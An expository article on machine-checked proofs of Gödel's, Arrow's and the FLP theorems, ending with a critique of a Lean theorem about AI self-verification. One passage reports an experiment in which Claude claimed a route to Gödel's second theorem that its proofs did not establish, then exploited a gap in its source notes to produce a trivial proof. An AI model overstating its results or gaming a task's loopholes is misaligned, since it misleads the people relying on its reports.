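For example, let A be Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, T proves "If T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T proves the conjecture itself. The second incompleteness theorem is the case where A is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(T).

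These proofs need all three conditions D1, D2 and D3, but use nothing else about the formula Prov. Rosser's work suggests a rival formula, under which A is provable if A has a proof and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬A. In a consistent theory the two formulas are true of exactly the same sentences. Yet T proves the consistency statement that uses Rosser's formula, because ¬⊥ has a proof in T and T proves that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of ⊥. Saitou and Noguchi include a machine-checked proof of this fact. Logicians disagree over which formulas really express consistency, and this matters for proof assistants that verify themselves.

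### Machine checks of the first theorem

Natarajan Shankar completed the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in his 1986 thesis at the University of Texas. He used Nqthm, a later version of the prover in which Boyer and Moore had proved the halting theorem. Shankar wrote an interpreter for LISP and proved that the theory could represent its computations. This took a great deal of work, but it let him write all the functions that handle Gödel codes as ordinary LISP programs.

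The next proof came nineteen years later in O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, which proved Rosser's version of the first theorem for a weak system of arithmetic and its extensions. To apply the result to Peano arithmetic, which has induction for all formulas, O'Connor had to show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which he did in Coq's own logic. Much of the work went into basic operations. Three lemmas about substituting a term for a variable took 1,900 lines because he had to prove them simultaneously.

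John Harrison's proof in HOL Light is by far the shortest of the three. It uses general results that connect the truth of simple formulas with their provability. In Rocq, Dominik Kirst and Marc Hermes instead derived incompleteness from undecidability. No algorithm decides Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in integers. They reduced this problem to provability in arithmetic, showing that provability is undecidable too. Incompleteness follows because, if T were consistent and complete, a program could decide whether any sentence A is provable by listing all proofs in T until it found one of A or of ¬A.

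### Why the second theorem took 28 years longer

*A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Paulson, 2014) presents proofs of both theorems in Isabelle, including the first machine-checked proof of the second. Paulson's theory describes hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. It is equivalent to Peano arithmetic but makes formulas and proofs easier to code, because a pair of sets is itself a set, whereas coding in arithmetic typically requires facts about prime numbers or remainders. Paulson followed a detailed written proof that the logician Stanisław Świerczkowski published in 2003.

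Paulson distinguishes three levels of proving a sentence A: informally, as a formal proof of A in the theory, and as a formal proof in the theory that A is provable. Each level takes far more work than the one before. Most of the reasoning for the first incompleteness theorem can be done outside the theory. Paulson proved in Isabelle that every true Σ₁-like sentence about sets has a proof in the theory, which gives D1 without writing that proof out. D3, however, requires proving general facts about the theory's own formulas, substitutions and proofs within the theory itself.

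Even obvious facts need long proofs at that level. In the technical companion paper, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2015), Paulson reports needing nearly 150 lines to prove that substitution works as expected on terms built with the theory's one operation. The groundwork on sequences and syntax for D3 took more than 2,800 lines, much of it cut and paste.

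The project took about a year of Paulson's spare time. He spent two weeks on the underlying set theory, five months on coding formulas and proofs, two more months reaching the first theorem, and four on the second. This labour explains only part of the delay. Paulson suggests that earlier researchers did not know of Świerczkowski's proof, and that the other published proofs left out too much detail. Gödel labelled his 1931 paper "Part I" but never published the sequel in which he meant to prove the second theorem in detail.

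### Gaps in the published proofs

Świerczkowski's text also had gaps, the main ones in the proof of D3. The usual proof of D3 is by induction on how a formula is built, which requires a more general claim about formulas with variables. For x ∈ y, the claim is that if x is a member of y, then the theory proves the sentence obtained by replacing x and y with explicit terms for their values.

Świerczkowski and George Boolos, who wrote a standard textbook on provability, both express this with a function Q, where Q(x) is the code of a term for x. The theory has no symbol for Q, so both books treat a formula containing Q(x) as an abbreviation for "there is an x′ that codes a term for x, and…". Paulson found that this doesn't work if taken literally, because x remains a free variable inside the coded formula. The value of x could be the code of the variable y, and the next step, which substitutes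 for y, would then change that value.

Paulson's corrected version replaces x with a new variable x′ in the coded formula and places the assumption that x′ codes a term for x outside that formula. Such a term contains no variables, so later substitutions do not change x′. Boolos had also stated that the formula has the same free variables before and after the transformation, but the two have none in common.

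The other gap concerned sets with several names. The set {0, 1} can be built by adding 0 first or 1 first, so Q(x) is not well defined unless one picks a standard term for each set. Świerczkowski proposed picking these terms by ordering all the sets, but he did not finish the argument. Paulson avoided the ordering by replacing the function Q with a relation that holds between a set and every term for it. He then proved the claims for "is a member of" and "is a subset of" in a single induction of under 450 lines.

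Neither gap cast doubt on the theorem, and Paulson offers his criticisms as a sign of how complex the material is. But experts had read these proofs for years without repairing the steps, which the proof assistant would not accept as written.

### General versions, Lean and an AI-written proof

Paulson's proof is for one particular theory. In *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2026), the current version of work first presented in 2019, Popescu and Traytel instead start from a partly unspecified logic and identify conditions under which the theorems hold. They compare several approaches from the literature, including Robert Jeroslow's variant of the second theorem, in which consistency means that no sentence is both provable and refutable. They also use two concrete instances in Isabelle to confirm that their conditions can be met.

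In the Foundation project, Saitou and Noguchi first prove the theorems for any formula that satisfies D1 to D3, then construct the standard provability formula in arithmetic and show that it satisfies these conditions. To avoid writing long proofs inside IΣ₁, they use the completeness theorem, by which a statement is provable from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies them. In Lean, they show that a statement is true in an arbitrary structure satisfying IΣ₁ and conclude that it is provable in IΣ₁.

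Both incompleteness theorems were complete, with no `sorry`, on 4 September 2024. Here is the project's statement of Löb's theorem, with parentheses added:

```
variable {T : ArithmeticTheory} [T.Δ₁] [IΣ₁ ≼ T] {σ : ArithmeticSentence}

theorem löb_theorem : T ⊢ (provabilityPred T σ ➝ σ) → T ⊢ σ
```

The long arrow is implication in the language of T, and the short arrow is implication in Lean. Both conditions on T are in the `variable` line, not the `theorem` line below it, and Lean applies them to the theorems about T that follow. `[T.Δ₁]` requires the axioms of T to have a mechanically checkable definition, and `[IΣ₁ ≼ T]` requires T to extend IΣ₁. The project also includes proofs that Peano arithmetic and IΣ₁ satisfy all the hypotheses, so the theorems apply to real theories.

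The project was still growing in September 2026 and had no incompleteness theorems for set theories such as ZF, because nobody on it had yet checked the required translation of arithmetic into set theory. Its second incompleteness theorem is also limited when a program can list the axioms of T but no program can decide whether a given sentence is one of them. A standard trick then replaces the axioms with an equivalent decidable set, and the Lean theorem shows only that T cannot prove the consistency statement written for the new set. Mathematicians know that this statement is equivalent to the one for the original axioms, but a machine-checked proof of the equivalence would require carrying out the trick inside arithmetic.

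Saitou and Noguchi proved the incompleteness theorems without AI. For later results in logic, they wrote the formal statements themselves and left many of the proofs to Claude, Anthropic's language model. They also had an AI system write a long proof about Peano arithmetic. The proof has no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but they will not count it as a result until a person has finished checking its definitions and statements.

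*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes an experiment that supports this caution. Claude wrote all the code in Agda, another proof assistant based on type theory. Binary recursive arithmetic has functions defined by recursion but no quantifiers. In the first attempt, Claude worked alone for several days from a paper that contained a false theorem. It failed to prove that theorem and announced another route to Gödel's result, but what it had proved had very little to do with that result.

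Coquand then switched to lecture notes from 1963, which use a function to list the codes of all theorems. The notes did not require the function to list only theorems, and Claude used this omission to give a very short proof of "the second incompleteness theorem". Suppose that the function also lists the code of 0 = 1. The theory can calculate that 0 = 1 is on the list, so if it also proves that 0 = 1 is never on the list, it is inconsistent. The argument is valid but trivial, because being on the list no longer means being provable.

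In the final version, the function outputs the code of 0 = 0 whenever its input does not code a proof, so it lists only theorems. Coquand also had to supply steps missing from the notes, including an induction, inside the theory, to show that the code of a numeral contains no variables. Paulson had corrected Boolos and Świerczkowski on a similar point.

The table compares the main developments. Paulson collected the first four line counts but considers such comparisons almost meaningless because the projects differ so much.

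| Year | Author | Proof assistant | Theory | Theorems | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Shankar | Nqthm | Hereditarily finite sets | First | 20,000 |
| 2005 | O'Connor | Coq | Weak arithmetic and its extensions | First | 47,000 |
| Not reported | Harrison | HOL Light | Arithmetic | First | 4,400 |
| 2014 | Paulson | Isabelle | Hereditarily finite sets | Both | 12,400 |
| 2019 | Popescu and Traytel | Isabelle | Any logic that meets the listed conditions | Both | Not reported |
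| 2024 | Saitou and Noguchi | Lean 4 | R₀ or IΣ₁ and their extensions | Both | Not reported |
| 2026 | Coquand | Agda | Recursive arithmetic without quantifiers | Both | About 50,000 |

### What the exact conditions allow

The machine checks give strong reason to trust every step of these proofs, and they make the theorems' conditions exact. They did not extend the theorems to any kind of theory that logicians had thought exempt from them. In some respects the checked versions cover less than the textbook theorems. Paulson's version applies only to his set theory with at most one additional axiom, which must be true, and the Lean version does not yet cover set theory.

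The second theorem prevents T from proving Con(T), but T may prove that a weaker theory is consistent. For example, Peano arithmetic proves the consistency of IΣ₁, although the Foundation project has not yet checked this result. Lean's logic proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and the project has checked that result.

The condition that T contains enough arithmetic also excludes some theories. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is consistent and complete, and a program can decide all its sentences. The logician Dan Willard constructed weak theories that prove their own consistency. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is also a complete and consistent theory, but no program can list its axioms.

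## Arrow's voting theorem and the impossibility of guaranteed consensus

A theory that lacks one of the conditions in Gödel's theorems can escape their conclusion. Designers of practical systems get around impossibility theorems in the same way, by choosing a condition to give up. Two theorems from outside logic illustrate this, one about voting and one about computers that have to agree over a network. Both have machine-checked proofs.

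### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group should combine its members' preferences. Take a finite set of voters N and a finite set of options A. Each voter ranks the options, with ties allowed. A voting rule f takes one ranking from each voter and returns a ranking for the group, again with ties allowed. Arrow's theorem has three conditions:

- Unanimity: if every voter ranks a strictly above b, so does the group.
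- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b.
- There are at least three options.

Under these conditions the rule has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three voters rank the options a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majorities form a cycle. Declaring a three-way tie whenever this happens violates independence. If the third voter changes to c > b > a, the majorities give b > c > a. The group now ranks b above c instead of level with it, although no voter has changed their order of b and c.

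Here is the first of three short proofs by the economist John Geanakoplos, which both early machine-checked versions followed.

1. If every voter puts b at the very top or very bottom, so does the group. Otherwise the group would rank some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some option c. Let every voter move c above a without moving either past b, which is possible because b is at one end. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, and so a at least as high as c. By unanimity it ranks c above a, a contradiction.
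2. Start with b at the bottom of every ranking, and let the voters move it to the top one at a time. By unanimity, b starts at the bottom of the group's ranking and ends at the top. By step 1 it is never in between, so it jumps when one particular voter, n, makes the move.
3. Voter n decides between any two options a and c other than b. Suppose n ranks a above c. Put b between them in n's ranking, and in every other ranking put b at the end where it was when n moved. All voters now order a and b as they did just before the jump, so the group ranks a above b. They order b and c as they did just after it, so the group ranks b above c. The group therefore ranks a above c, and moving b had no effect on that.
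4. Voter n also decides between a and b. Applying steps 2 and 3 to a third option c gives a voter m who decides between a and b. But n's move in step 2 changed the group's order of a and b while all other voters stood still, so m must be n.

### Gaps that Mizar and Isabelle exposed

*Formalizing Arrow's theorem* (Wiedijk, 2009) describes a Mizar version that took five working days, two of them spent on a false start. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (Nipkow, 2009) presents Isabelle versions of Geanakoplos's first and third proofs. Nipkow had finished the first of these versions in 2002.

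Both found a missing case in step 1. The argument moves c above a, which makes sense only if a and c are different options. We know only that the group doesn't put b at an end, and that could be because a single option is tied with b. The repair is to compare b with another option d, since either result gives two different options to use. This took about 20 lines in Isabelle.

The third proof had a larger gap. Its main lemma states that if the voters order a and b in one situation exactly as they order a′ and b′ in another, the group must treat the two pairs alike. In 2002 Nipkow told Geanakoplos that the proof did not cover the cases a = b′ or b = a′. The version published in 2005 covered the case where both equations hold, but still omitted the cases where only one does. A 2007 textbook chapter by Noam Nisan followed that version and also left cases out. When Nipkow asked about one of them,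 Nisan replied that it could not occur, but his argument treated the two situations as the same. All the missing cases could be proved, so the theorem still holds.

Wiedijk first formalized unanimity as "if every voter ranks a at least as high as b, so does the group". This makes the theorem false, because a rule that always declares all options tied satisfies the conditions and has no dictator. He noticed the mistake because he could not complete the proof. A mistaken statement that is true would not be caught this way.

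### Voting without a dictator

With only two options, majority voting satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. With three or more, designers can restrict the rankings or ask voters for more than a ranking. Restricting the rankings gives up the requirement, built into the definition of f, that the rule work for every combination of rankings.

Suppose the options lie on a line, like possible tax rates, and each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the farther they are from it in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works for such "single-peaked" preferences. Assume an odd number of voters and no ties, and line the voters up by their favourites. The middle voter's favourite beats any option to its left, because the middle voter and everyone to that voter's right form a majority that prefers it. By the same argument it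 beats any option to its right, so it ranks first for the group. Removing it and repeating the argument gives second place, and so on. No cycle can arise, and the rule satisfies unanimity and independence without a dictator. But cycles can return if voters care about two separate issues, because their preferences may no longer fit on one line.

In score voting, each voter gives every option a number, and the group ranks the options by their totals. Which of the theorem's hypotheses it violates depends on the formal statement. In Wiedijk's version a ballot is only a ranking, so the theorem does not cover score voting. Nipkow's first version represents each ranking by numbers because Isabelle can do much of the arithmetic automatically. His theorem therefore covers score voting, which satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, so it must violate independence.

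The following scores confirm this:

| | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Before: voter 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Before: voter 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Before: total | 6 | 15 |
| After: voter 1 | 5 | 6 |
| After: voter 2 | 10 | 0 |
| After: total | 15 | 6 |

Voter 1 prefers b and voter 2 prefers a both times, but the group's order reverses. A weaker kind of independence still holds, since the order of a and b depends only on the scores those two options receive. However, the voters' scores have to be comparable, and a voter can gain by exaggerating. Ranked ballots have a similar weakness. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Nipkow also checked, any rule that picks one winner from ranked ballots and can elect any of at least three options either has a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

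### Consensus when one computer may crash

Suppose several computers hold parts of a database and must all either record a transaction or discard it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that, under certain conditions, no protocol can guarantee a decision. Researchers call this the FLP theorem.

In their model, each of two or more processes starts with 0 or 1. The processes are deterministic, meaning that a process's state and the message it receives fix what it does next. They are also asynchronous. Every message to a running process eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes or on how slowly a process runs, and the processes have no synchronised clocks. A process therefore can't tell whether another has crashed or is just slow. At most one process may crash. A successful protocol has to meet three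 requirements:

- Agreement: no two processes decide on different values.
- Nontriviality: both 0 and 1 are possible decisions.
- Termination: in every run, some process eventually decides.

The theorem states that no protocol meets all three. To prove it, suppose that one does. Call a state of the whole system bivalent if both decisions are still possible from it.

1. Some starting state is bivalent. Otherwise, each starting state would lead to a fixed decision, and some would lead to 0 and others to 1. By changing one process's input at a time, we could find two starting states with different decisions that differ only in the input of one process p. If p crashes at once, the other processes cannot tell these states apart, so they reach the same decision from both, a contradiction.
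2. From any bivalent state with a message m waiting for a process p, the system can reach another bivalent state by a series of steps that ends with p receiving m. Otherwise, delivering m would always settle the decision. There would then be a state C, and a state C′ one step later, such that delivering m leads to 0 from one and to 1 from the other. If a process other than p takes the step from C to C′, it makes no difference whether that step comes before or after the delivery of m. A state settled on one value would then lead to a state settled on the other, which is impossible. If p takes the step, let p pause in C. The other processes must decide without it, because p might have crashed. But p can then wake up and either receive m directly or take the other step first, and these lead to different decisions. The others have already decided, so this is a contradiction too.
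3. Repeat step 2 forever, giving each process a turn and delivering its oldest message. The system stays bivalent and never decides.

No process crashes in this endless run. The possibility of a crash still matters because it means the protocol must be able to decide even when any one process is missing.

### The FLP theorem in Isabelle

In *A constructive proof for FLP* (2016), Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues checked the FLP theorem in Isabelle, following a 2004 proof by Hagen Völzer. Völzer claimed that once a process has decided on a value, the others can reach only that value, whichever single process falls silent, and that this follows directly from the definitions. They found that proving it also required agreement and a form of termination. Proving that the endless run is fair, in the sense that every running process eventually receives its messages, took a lot of extra work.

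The formal theorem assumes termination, agreement and validity (any decision must be some process's input) and concludes `False`, so the three cannot all hold. Bisping and colleagues also constructed a small system of two processes that satisfies the description of the network, to show that the description is consistent on its own.

A protocol can also easily meet any two of the requirements. A protocol that always decides 0 satisfies agreement and termination. One in which each process decides its own input value satisfies validity and termination, and one that never decides satisfies agreement and validity.

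The theorem also depends on a hypothesis that its own text doesn't state. Isabelle lets users state shared assumptions once, in a named context called a locale. This theorem's locale formalizes tolerance of a crash by requiring that, from every reachable state, all the processes but one can reach a decision without the remaining one.

### Protocols that reach consensus

Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result did not show such problems to be unsolvable in practice. They concluded that designers needed more realistic assumptions about timing, or less strict requirements such as termination with probability 1. The machine check confirms that the conditions conflict, but designers still have to decide which one to give up.

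"Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process" gives an example of a deterministic protocol that guarantees a decision if a majority of processes are running at the start and none crashes later, even though nobody knows in advance which processes are dead. This drops the assumption that a process may crash at any time.

Ben-Or, in *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983), gave up determinism. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) sets out his protocol for 2f + 1 processes, of which up to f may crash. In each round, every process does the following:

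1. It sends its current value to all and waits for f + 1 values.
2. If all of these are the same, it proposes that value to all. Otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for f + 1 proposals or blanks.
3. If it has received f + 1 proposals for one value, it decides on that value. If it has received only blanks, it flips a coin to choose its next value. If it has received a mixture, it adopts the proposed value.

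Any two groups of f + 1 processes have a member in common, so a round can't produce proposals for both 0 and 1. For the same reason, if one process decides on a value, every other process that completes the round has received at least one proposal for it, so they all start the next round with that value and decide on it. Agreement therefore holds however the coins fall. Endless runs still exist, but they have probability 0 because the coins will eventually give all running processes the same value. Ben-Or's protocol weakens termination from "in every run" to "with probability 1". With many processes, the protocol can take a very large number of rounds.

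Other designers stopped assuming full asynchrony. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), considered networks where message delays and the relative speeds of processes have limits that nobody knows in advance. A protocol can keep lengthening its waits until they exceed the true limit. Giving up on a slow process too early delays the decision but does not produce conflicting decisions. The DISC conference (2007) awarded the paper a prize and credited it with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems. Paxos and Raft, which many distributed databases use, work on the same principle. They never let two machines commit to different values, and they make progress whenever the network is stable enough and a majority of machines is running.

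Several of the conditions that designers gave up are not listed as hypotheses in the theorem's statement. The table shows where they appear in the formal versions.

| Condition given up | Where the formal version contains it | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| At least three options | Hypothesis in Mizar, axiom about the set of options in Isabelle | Majority voting on two options |
| Every combination of rankings is allowed | Type of the voting rule | Majority voting with single-peaked preferences |
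| Processes are deterministic | Type of the function that gives a process's next state | Consensus with probability 1 |
| No limits on delay or speed | Definition of a run | Consensus once the network is stable |
| A process may crash at any moment | Locale around the theorem | Deterministic consensus among the processes that are running at the start |

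## A Lean theorem said to show that no AI can fully verify itself

The formal versions of Arrow's theorem and the FLP theorem contain conditions that appear only in types, definitions and surrounding context. A recent theorem about AI also has to be read together with these. In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself* (2026), Nova Spivack claims that no sufficiently expressive AI system can have an internal procedure that correctly certifies all nontrivial properties of itself, and that greater capability won't help. His evidence is a Lean theorem named `no_total_self_certifier`, which he describes as machine-checked with no custom axioms.

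Spivack is a technology entrepreneur. The theorem belongs to his research programme No External Model Selection (NEMS), a series of 93 papers about what must be true of a universe with nothing outside it. He claims in *Introducing My Formal Research Program* that the same premise determines the structure of the Standard Model of particle physics. Lean's kernel checks each theorem separately, so the programme's ambition is not evidence for or against this theorem.

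### The formal statement

Spivack's *Research Abstracts* summarises the papers and names their main Lean theorems. The theorem `no_total_self_certifier` comes from Paper 30, which applies a more general result from Paper 29. The abstracts name the theorem's conditions but do not give them in symbols. The argument works if we read the conditions as follows.

Let X be the collection of objects that a certifier judges, such as programs. Write x ≃ y when x and y behave alike. Let S be a class of functions, such as all computable functions. Spivack calls S a strength because it limits how powerful a certifier may be.

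- A claim C is a property that each object in X either has or lacks.
- C is extensional if objects that behave alike agree on it: x ≃ y → (C(x) ↔ C(y)).
- C is nontrivial if some object a has it and some object b lacks it.
- A total internal self-certifier for C is a function V in S that answers yes or no for every object and is always right: V(x) = yes ↔ C(x), for all x in X.
- S has anti-decider closure if, for every V in S, it also contains the function F that sends x to b when V(x) = yes and to a when V(x) = no.
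- The fixed-point premise, `hFP`, is that for every such F there is an object d with d ≃ F(d).

The theorem is then: if S has anti-decider closure and `hFP` holds, every nontrivial extensional claim C satisfies

¬∃V ∈ S ∀x ∈ X: V(x) = yes ↔ C(x).

On this reading, "internal" means only that V belongs to S. The statement does not identify any object in X as the system that runs V.

The essay's term "diagonal-capable" refers to a way of satisfying the fixed-point premise. Paper 28 considers a class R of functions that a system can represent by codes. If R is closed under a diagonal construction, in which a code receives itself as input, then every function in R has a fixed point. The recursion theorem uses the same trick. Some classes are not closed in this way, such as Paper 28's example of a class that contains only the identity function on the natural numbers.

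According to the abstracts, anti-decider closure and `hFP` are premises of the theorem, so "zero custom axioms" does not cover them, whether they appear in the theorem's statement or in a structure that the statement mentions. Other NEMS theorems rely on such a structure, Arithmetic Self-Reference, which links the truth of a framework's records to whether programs halt. A theorem about all frameworks with this structure assumes this link.

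Spivack writes in *The Concepts Behind NEMS* that a formalized proof cannot contain hidden assumptions. This is true in the sense that an author using Lean must write down every assumption somewhere. But the essay about AI reports the axiom count without mentioning anti-decider closure or the fixed-point premise, so its readers cannot tell what the theorem assumes.

### The proof and its main premise

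Suppose that V is a total internal self-certifier for C.

1. By anti-decider closure, S contains the function F that sends x to b when V(x) = yes and to a when V(x) = no.
2. By `hFP`, there is an object d with d ≃ F(d).
3. If V(d) = yes, then F(d) is b, which lacks C. By extensionality d lacks C too, so V is wrong about d.
4. If V(d) = no, then F(d) is a, which has C. By extensionality d has C too, so V is wrong again.

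The argument is valid, and it depends almost entirely on the premise `hFP`. If V decides C correctly, F sends every object that has C to one that lacks it, and vice versa, so no object can behave like its own image under F. If we require fixed points only for functions F built from correct certifiers, the premise is therefore equivalent to the conclusion that no correct certifier exists. The hard part is showing that the premise holds for a particular X and S.

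It does hold for programs. Let X be all programs, let ≃ mean "computes the same function", and let S be the computable functions. If V is computable, so is F, and the recursion theorem provides d. Paper 29 includes this case as `halting_framework_no_decider_at_computable`, which Spivack derives using Mathlib's fixed-point theorem for program codes. The conclusion is a case of Rice's theorem, which Mathlib already contained. This case shows that the general theorem's hypotheses are consistent, but adds no new limit on what programs can decide.

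In other settings the fixed-point premise fails. Paper 30 includes a toy claim about natural numbers, "n equals 0", and allows all functions as certifiers, so a correct certifier exists. With a = 0 and b = 1, the function F sends 0 to 1 and every other number to 0, so it has no fixed point. Spivack presents such cases as a positive result, that total internal verifiers can exist when nothing supplies the premise. He calls this stratified self-certification.

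### The essay's informal proof

The essay instead starts with a certifier S for a property P and encodes the question "Does S answer 'no' to this input?" as an input to S. Either answer is false, because "yes" would mean that S answers "no", and "no" would mean that it doesn't.

Both cases are contradictory, but neither uses P. The argument refutes a procedure that correctly answers every yes-or-no question, including questions about its own answers. S was supposed to report whether something has P, for example whether a model is aligned. The argument gives no reason to think that a question about S's own answers can be turned into a question about P.

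The formal proof fills this gap with nontriviality and extensionality, two conditions that the essay defines but never uses in its argument. The examples a and b connect V's answer to P. Extensionality ensures that d, which runs V on its own code, has P exactly when V answers that it does not.

One of the essay's examples also shows why X has to be explicit. Spivack gives "the model outputs some token" (a word or piece of a word) as a trivial property, to which the theorem does not apply. Among all programs this property is not trivial, because some programs run forever and output nothing, and deciding which ones do is a form of the halting problem. The property is trivial only if X contains only models that always output something. Restricting X in this way means checking again that d belongs to X. If V always halts and X contains every program that always produces output, d does belong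 to X. If X contains only networks of one fixed design, it may contain no such d.

### Whether a deployed model meets the hypotheses

The essay asserts that all capable AI systems are diagonal-capable but does not specify X or S for any of them. According to Spivack's lexicon, they are diagonal-capable because a system that can run a universal computer can encode descriptions of its own computations and ask questions about them.

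If X is all programs and S is all computable functions, the theorem applies to any system whose certifier is an algorithm, including a laptop or an AI model that can write and run code. It implies that neither can correctly decide a nontrivial extensional property for every possible program, which is true but not specific to AI.

A language model by itself is more limited, because its weights are fixed and it reads prompts of limited length. If we also fix its random choices and cap the length of its answers, its whole behaviour is a finite table of prompts and answers. Any precisely defined property of that table can in principle be decided by checking every row. In practice the table is far too large to check, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Physical computers also have finite memory, but computer scientists still apply the halting theorem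 to idealised versions of them because exhaustive checking is infeasible for most real machines.

If S instead contains only the functions that one particular network can compute, anti-decider closure is doubtful. A network of fixed size can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. If V already uses all of it, the network may be unable to compute the function that runs V and then chooses between a and b. The fixed-point premise would also need its own proof, because the recursion theorem is about the set of all computable functions. Neither premise follows from a system's ability to describe itself.

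### One property of one system

Spivack describes the certifier as a procedure that "the system runs on itself" and that gives a reliable answer "for every input", but these are different tasks. In the theorem, V judges every object in X, and its error may be about an object unrelated to the system running V.

The essay's claim that no system can certify "all nontrivial extensional properties of itself" can be read in two ways. One is that, for any such property, no procedure is right about every program, and the theorem supports this reading. The other is that, for any single system, no procedure is right about every such property of it. This is also true if people may define the properties freely, but the reason has little to do with the system.

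To see why, take a program that prints 7 on every input. For each program e, define a property Q(e). If e halts, a program has Q(e) when it always prints 7. If e runs forever, a program has Q(e) when it does not always print 7. Either way, Q(e) depends only on behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it. The program that prints 7 has Q(e) exactly when e halts, so an algorithm that correctly answered every such question about this one program would solve the halting problem. The difficulty comes entirely from how the properties are defined, and an outside algorithm faces it too, so it is no reason to conclude that people cannot verify a program that prints 7.

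A system can also prove a single important property of itself without analysing most of its own code. Suppose that an AI agent can send messages only through a short filter, which cuts off anything after the first 1,000 characters. The agent can read the filter's code and prove that it never sends a longer message, whatever its neural network computes. This property depends on behaviour and is nontrivial, since many programs do send longer messages. The proof establishes much less than a proof that the agent is aligned, which would first require someone to define alignment as a formal property C.

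The theorem also allows V to answer "don't know". If F sends x to a whenever V gives that answer, and V gives it when asked whether d has C, then d behaves like a and has C. V has failed to identify that d has C, but it has not given a false answer. The proof rules out certifiers that always answer yes or no and are always right, while the essay's wider claim that no self-certifying AI is possible would also exclude certifiers that sometimes abstain.

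### Certifying upgrades

Paper 32 applies the same theorem to self-improvement. X is now a collection of proposed upgrades, and C(x) means that upgrade x is good. Given anti-decider closure and the fixed-point premise, `no_total_upgrade_certifier` shows that no V in S is right about every upgrade.

The essay infers from this that no version in a chain of self-improvements can guarantee that the next one is safe. This inference reverses the order of two quantifiers. The theorem shows that each certifier misjudges some upgrade, but not that every certifier misjudges the same upgrade. It also doesn't show whether the current certifier in an actual chain misjudges the next upgrade.

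The paper's actual claim is narrower, as Spivack writes in the abstract that total internal verifiers may exist for restricted classes of upgrades. For example, a system might allow itself to replace a sorting routine only with routines from a list already proved correct. A system could also adopt an upgrade only if a proof checker accepts a proof that the upgrade is safe, and otherwise keep its current version. It would reject some good upgrades but never adopt a bad one, provided that the checker accepts only valid proofs and the formal definition of "safe" is right.

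Löb's theorem creates a different obstacle, which can affect even a single upgrade if the successor will act on its own proofs in the same theory. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) worked on this problem in HOL4. By assuming that a certain very large infinity exists, they built a model of HOL4's logic inside that logic and used it to pass from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself. Under the stronger assumption of an infinite hierarchy of such infinities, they extended the method to a technique designed for verifying systems that replace themselves.

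### The diversity theorem

The essay cites one more Lean theorem, `diversity_necessary`, for the claim that improvement requires diverse external evaluators. Its proof needs no diagonal argument.

Take a finite set of claims and several verifiers. Verifier i has a coverage set Kᵢ, the claims that it can settle, and is always right about them. On all other claims it abstains. A protocol combines the verdicts. It is admissible if it never certifies a claim on which every verifier abstained. The group can therefore certify only claims that belong to at least one coverage set:

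certified coverage ⊆ K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ.

The group can certify more than any single member only if its members' coverage sets differ, because if every set equals the same K, their union is also K.

In *Why Diversity Is Not Just Good — It Is Structurally Necessary*, Spivack describes the requirement as "genuinely non-overlapping coverage sets", which is stronger than what the theorem requires. Verifiers that cover {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap, yet together they cover {1, 2, 3}, which is more than either covers alone. But having different sets doesn't guarantee an improvement. If one verifier covers {1} and another covers {1, 2}, the pair covers no more than the second alone.

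The theorem does not require the verifiers to be external. Two checking programs inside the same AI system can have different coverage sets, and the theorem applies equally to them. The theorem also does not support the essay's claim that adding diverse verifiers is the only way to increase coverage, because it compares groups of verifiers whose abilities are fixed. A single verifier can also cover more claims by searching longer for proofs or learning a new proof method.

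The theorem also assumes that verifiers are always right within their coverage. Real evaluators make mistakes, and having several of them check the same claims can reduce those mistakes. If three evaluators check the same claims, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. The theorem leaves out this benefit because its verifiers make no errors. Spivack addresses errors separately, arguing that redundancy protects a group only if its members do not all fail together. He also states that diversity is not sufficient for correctness. There are good practical reasons to have several kinds of evaluators examine an AI system, but the theorem adds only a small fact about unions of sets.

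### Judges outside the system

Spivack writes that the theorem constrains internal self-certification but not external verification, and uses this distinction to argue that outside evaluators are necessary. However, an external algorithm faces the same limit on the task in the theorem, because Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm.

Spivack partly agrees in later work. In *No Institution Can Be the Final Judge*, he argues that no single institution can cover all claims of a nontrivial kind without ever endorsing a false one or missing a true one. He adds that an AI system used to govern AI faces the barrier when it judges itself or other AI systems of the same type. In Paper 31, he shows that a group of verifiers and its protocol together count as one system, which meets the original barrier if it attempts universal certification.

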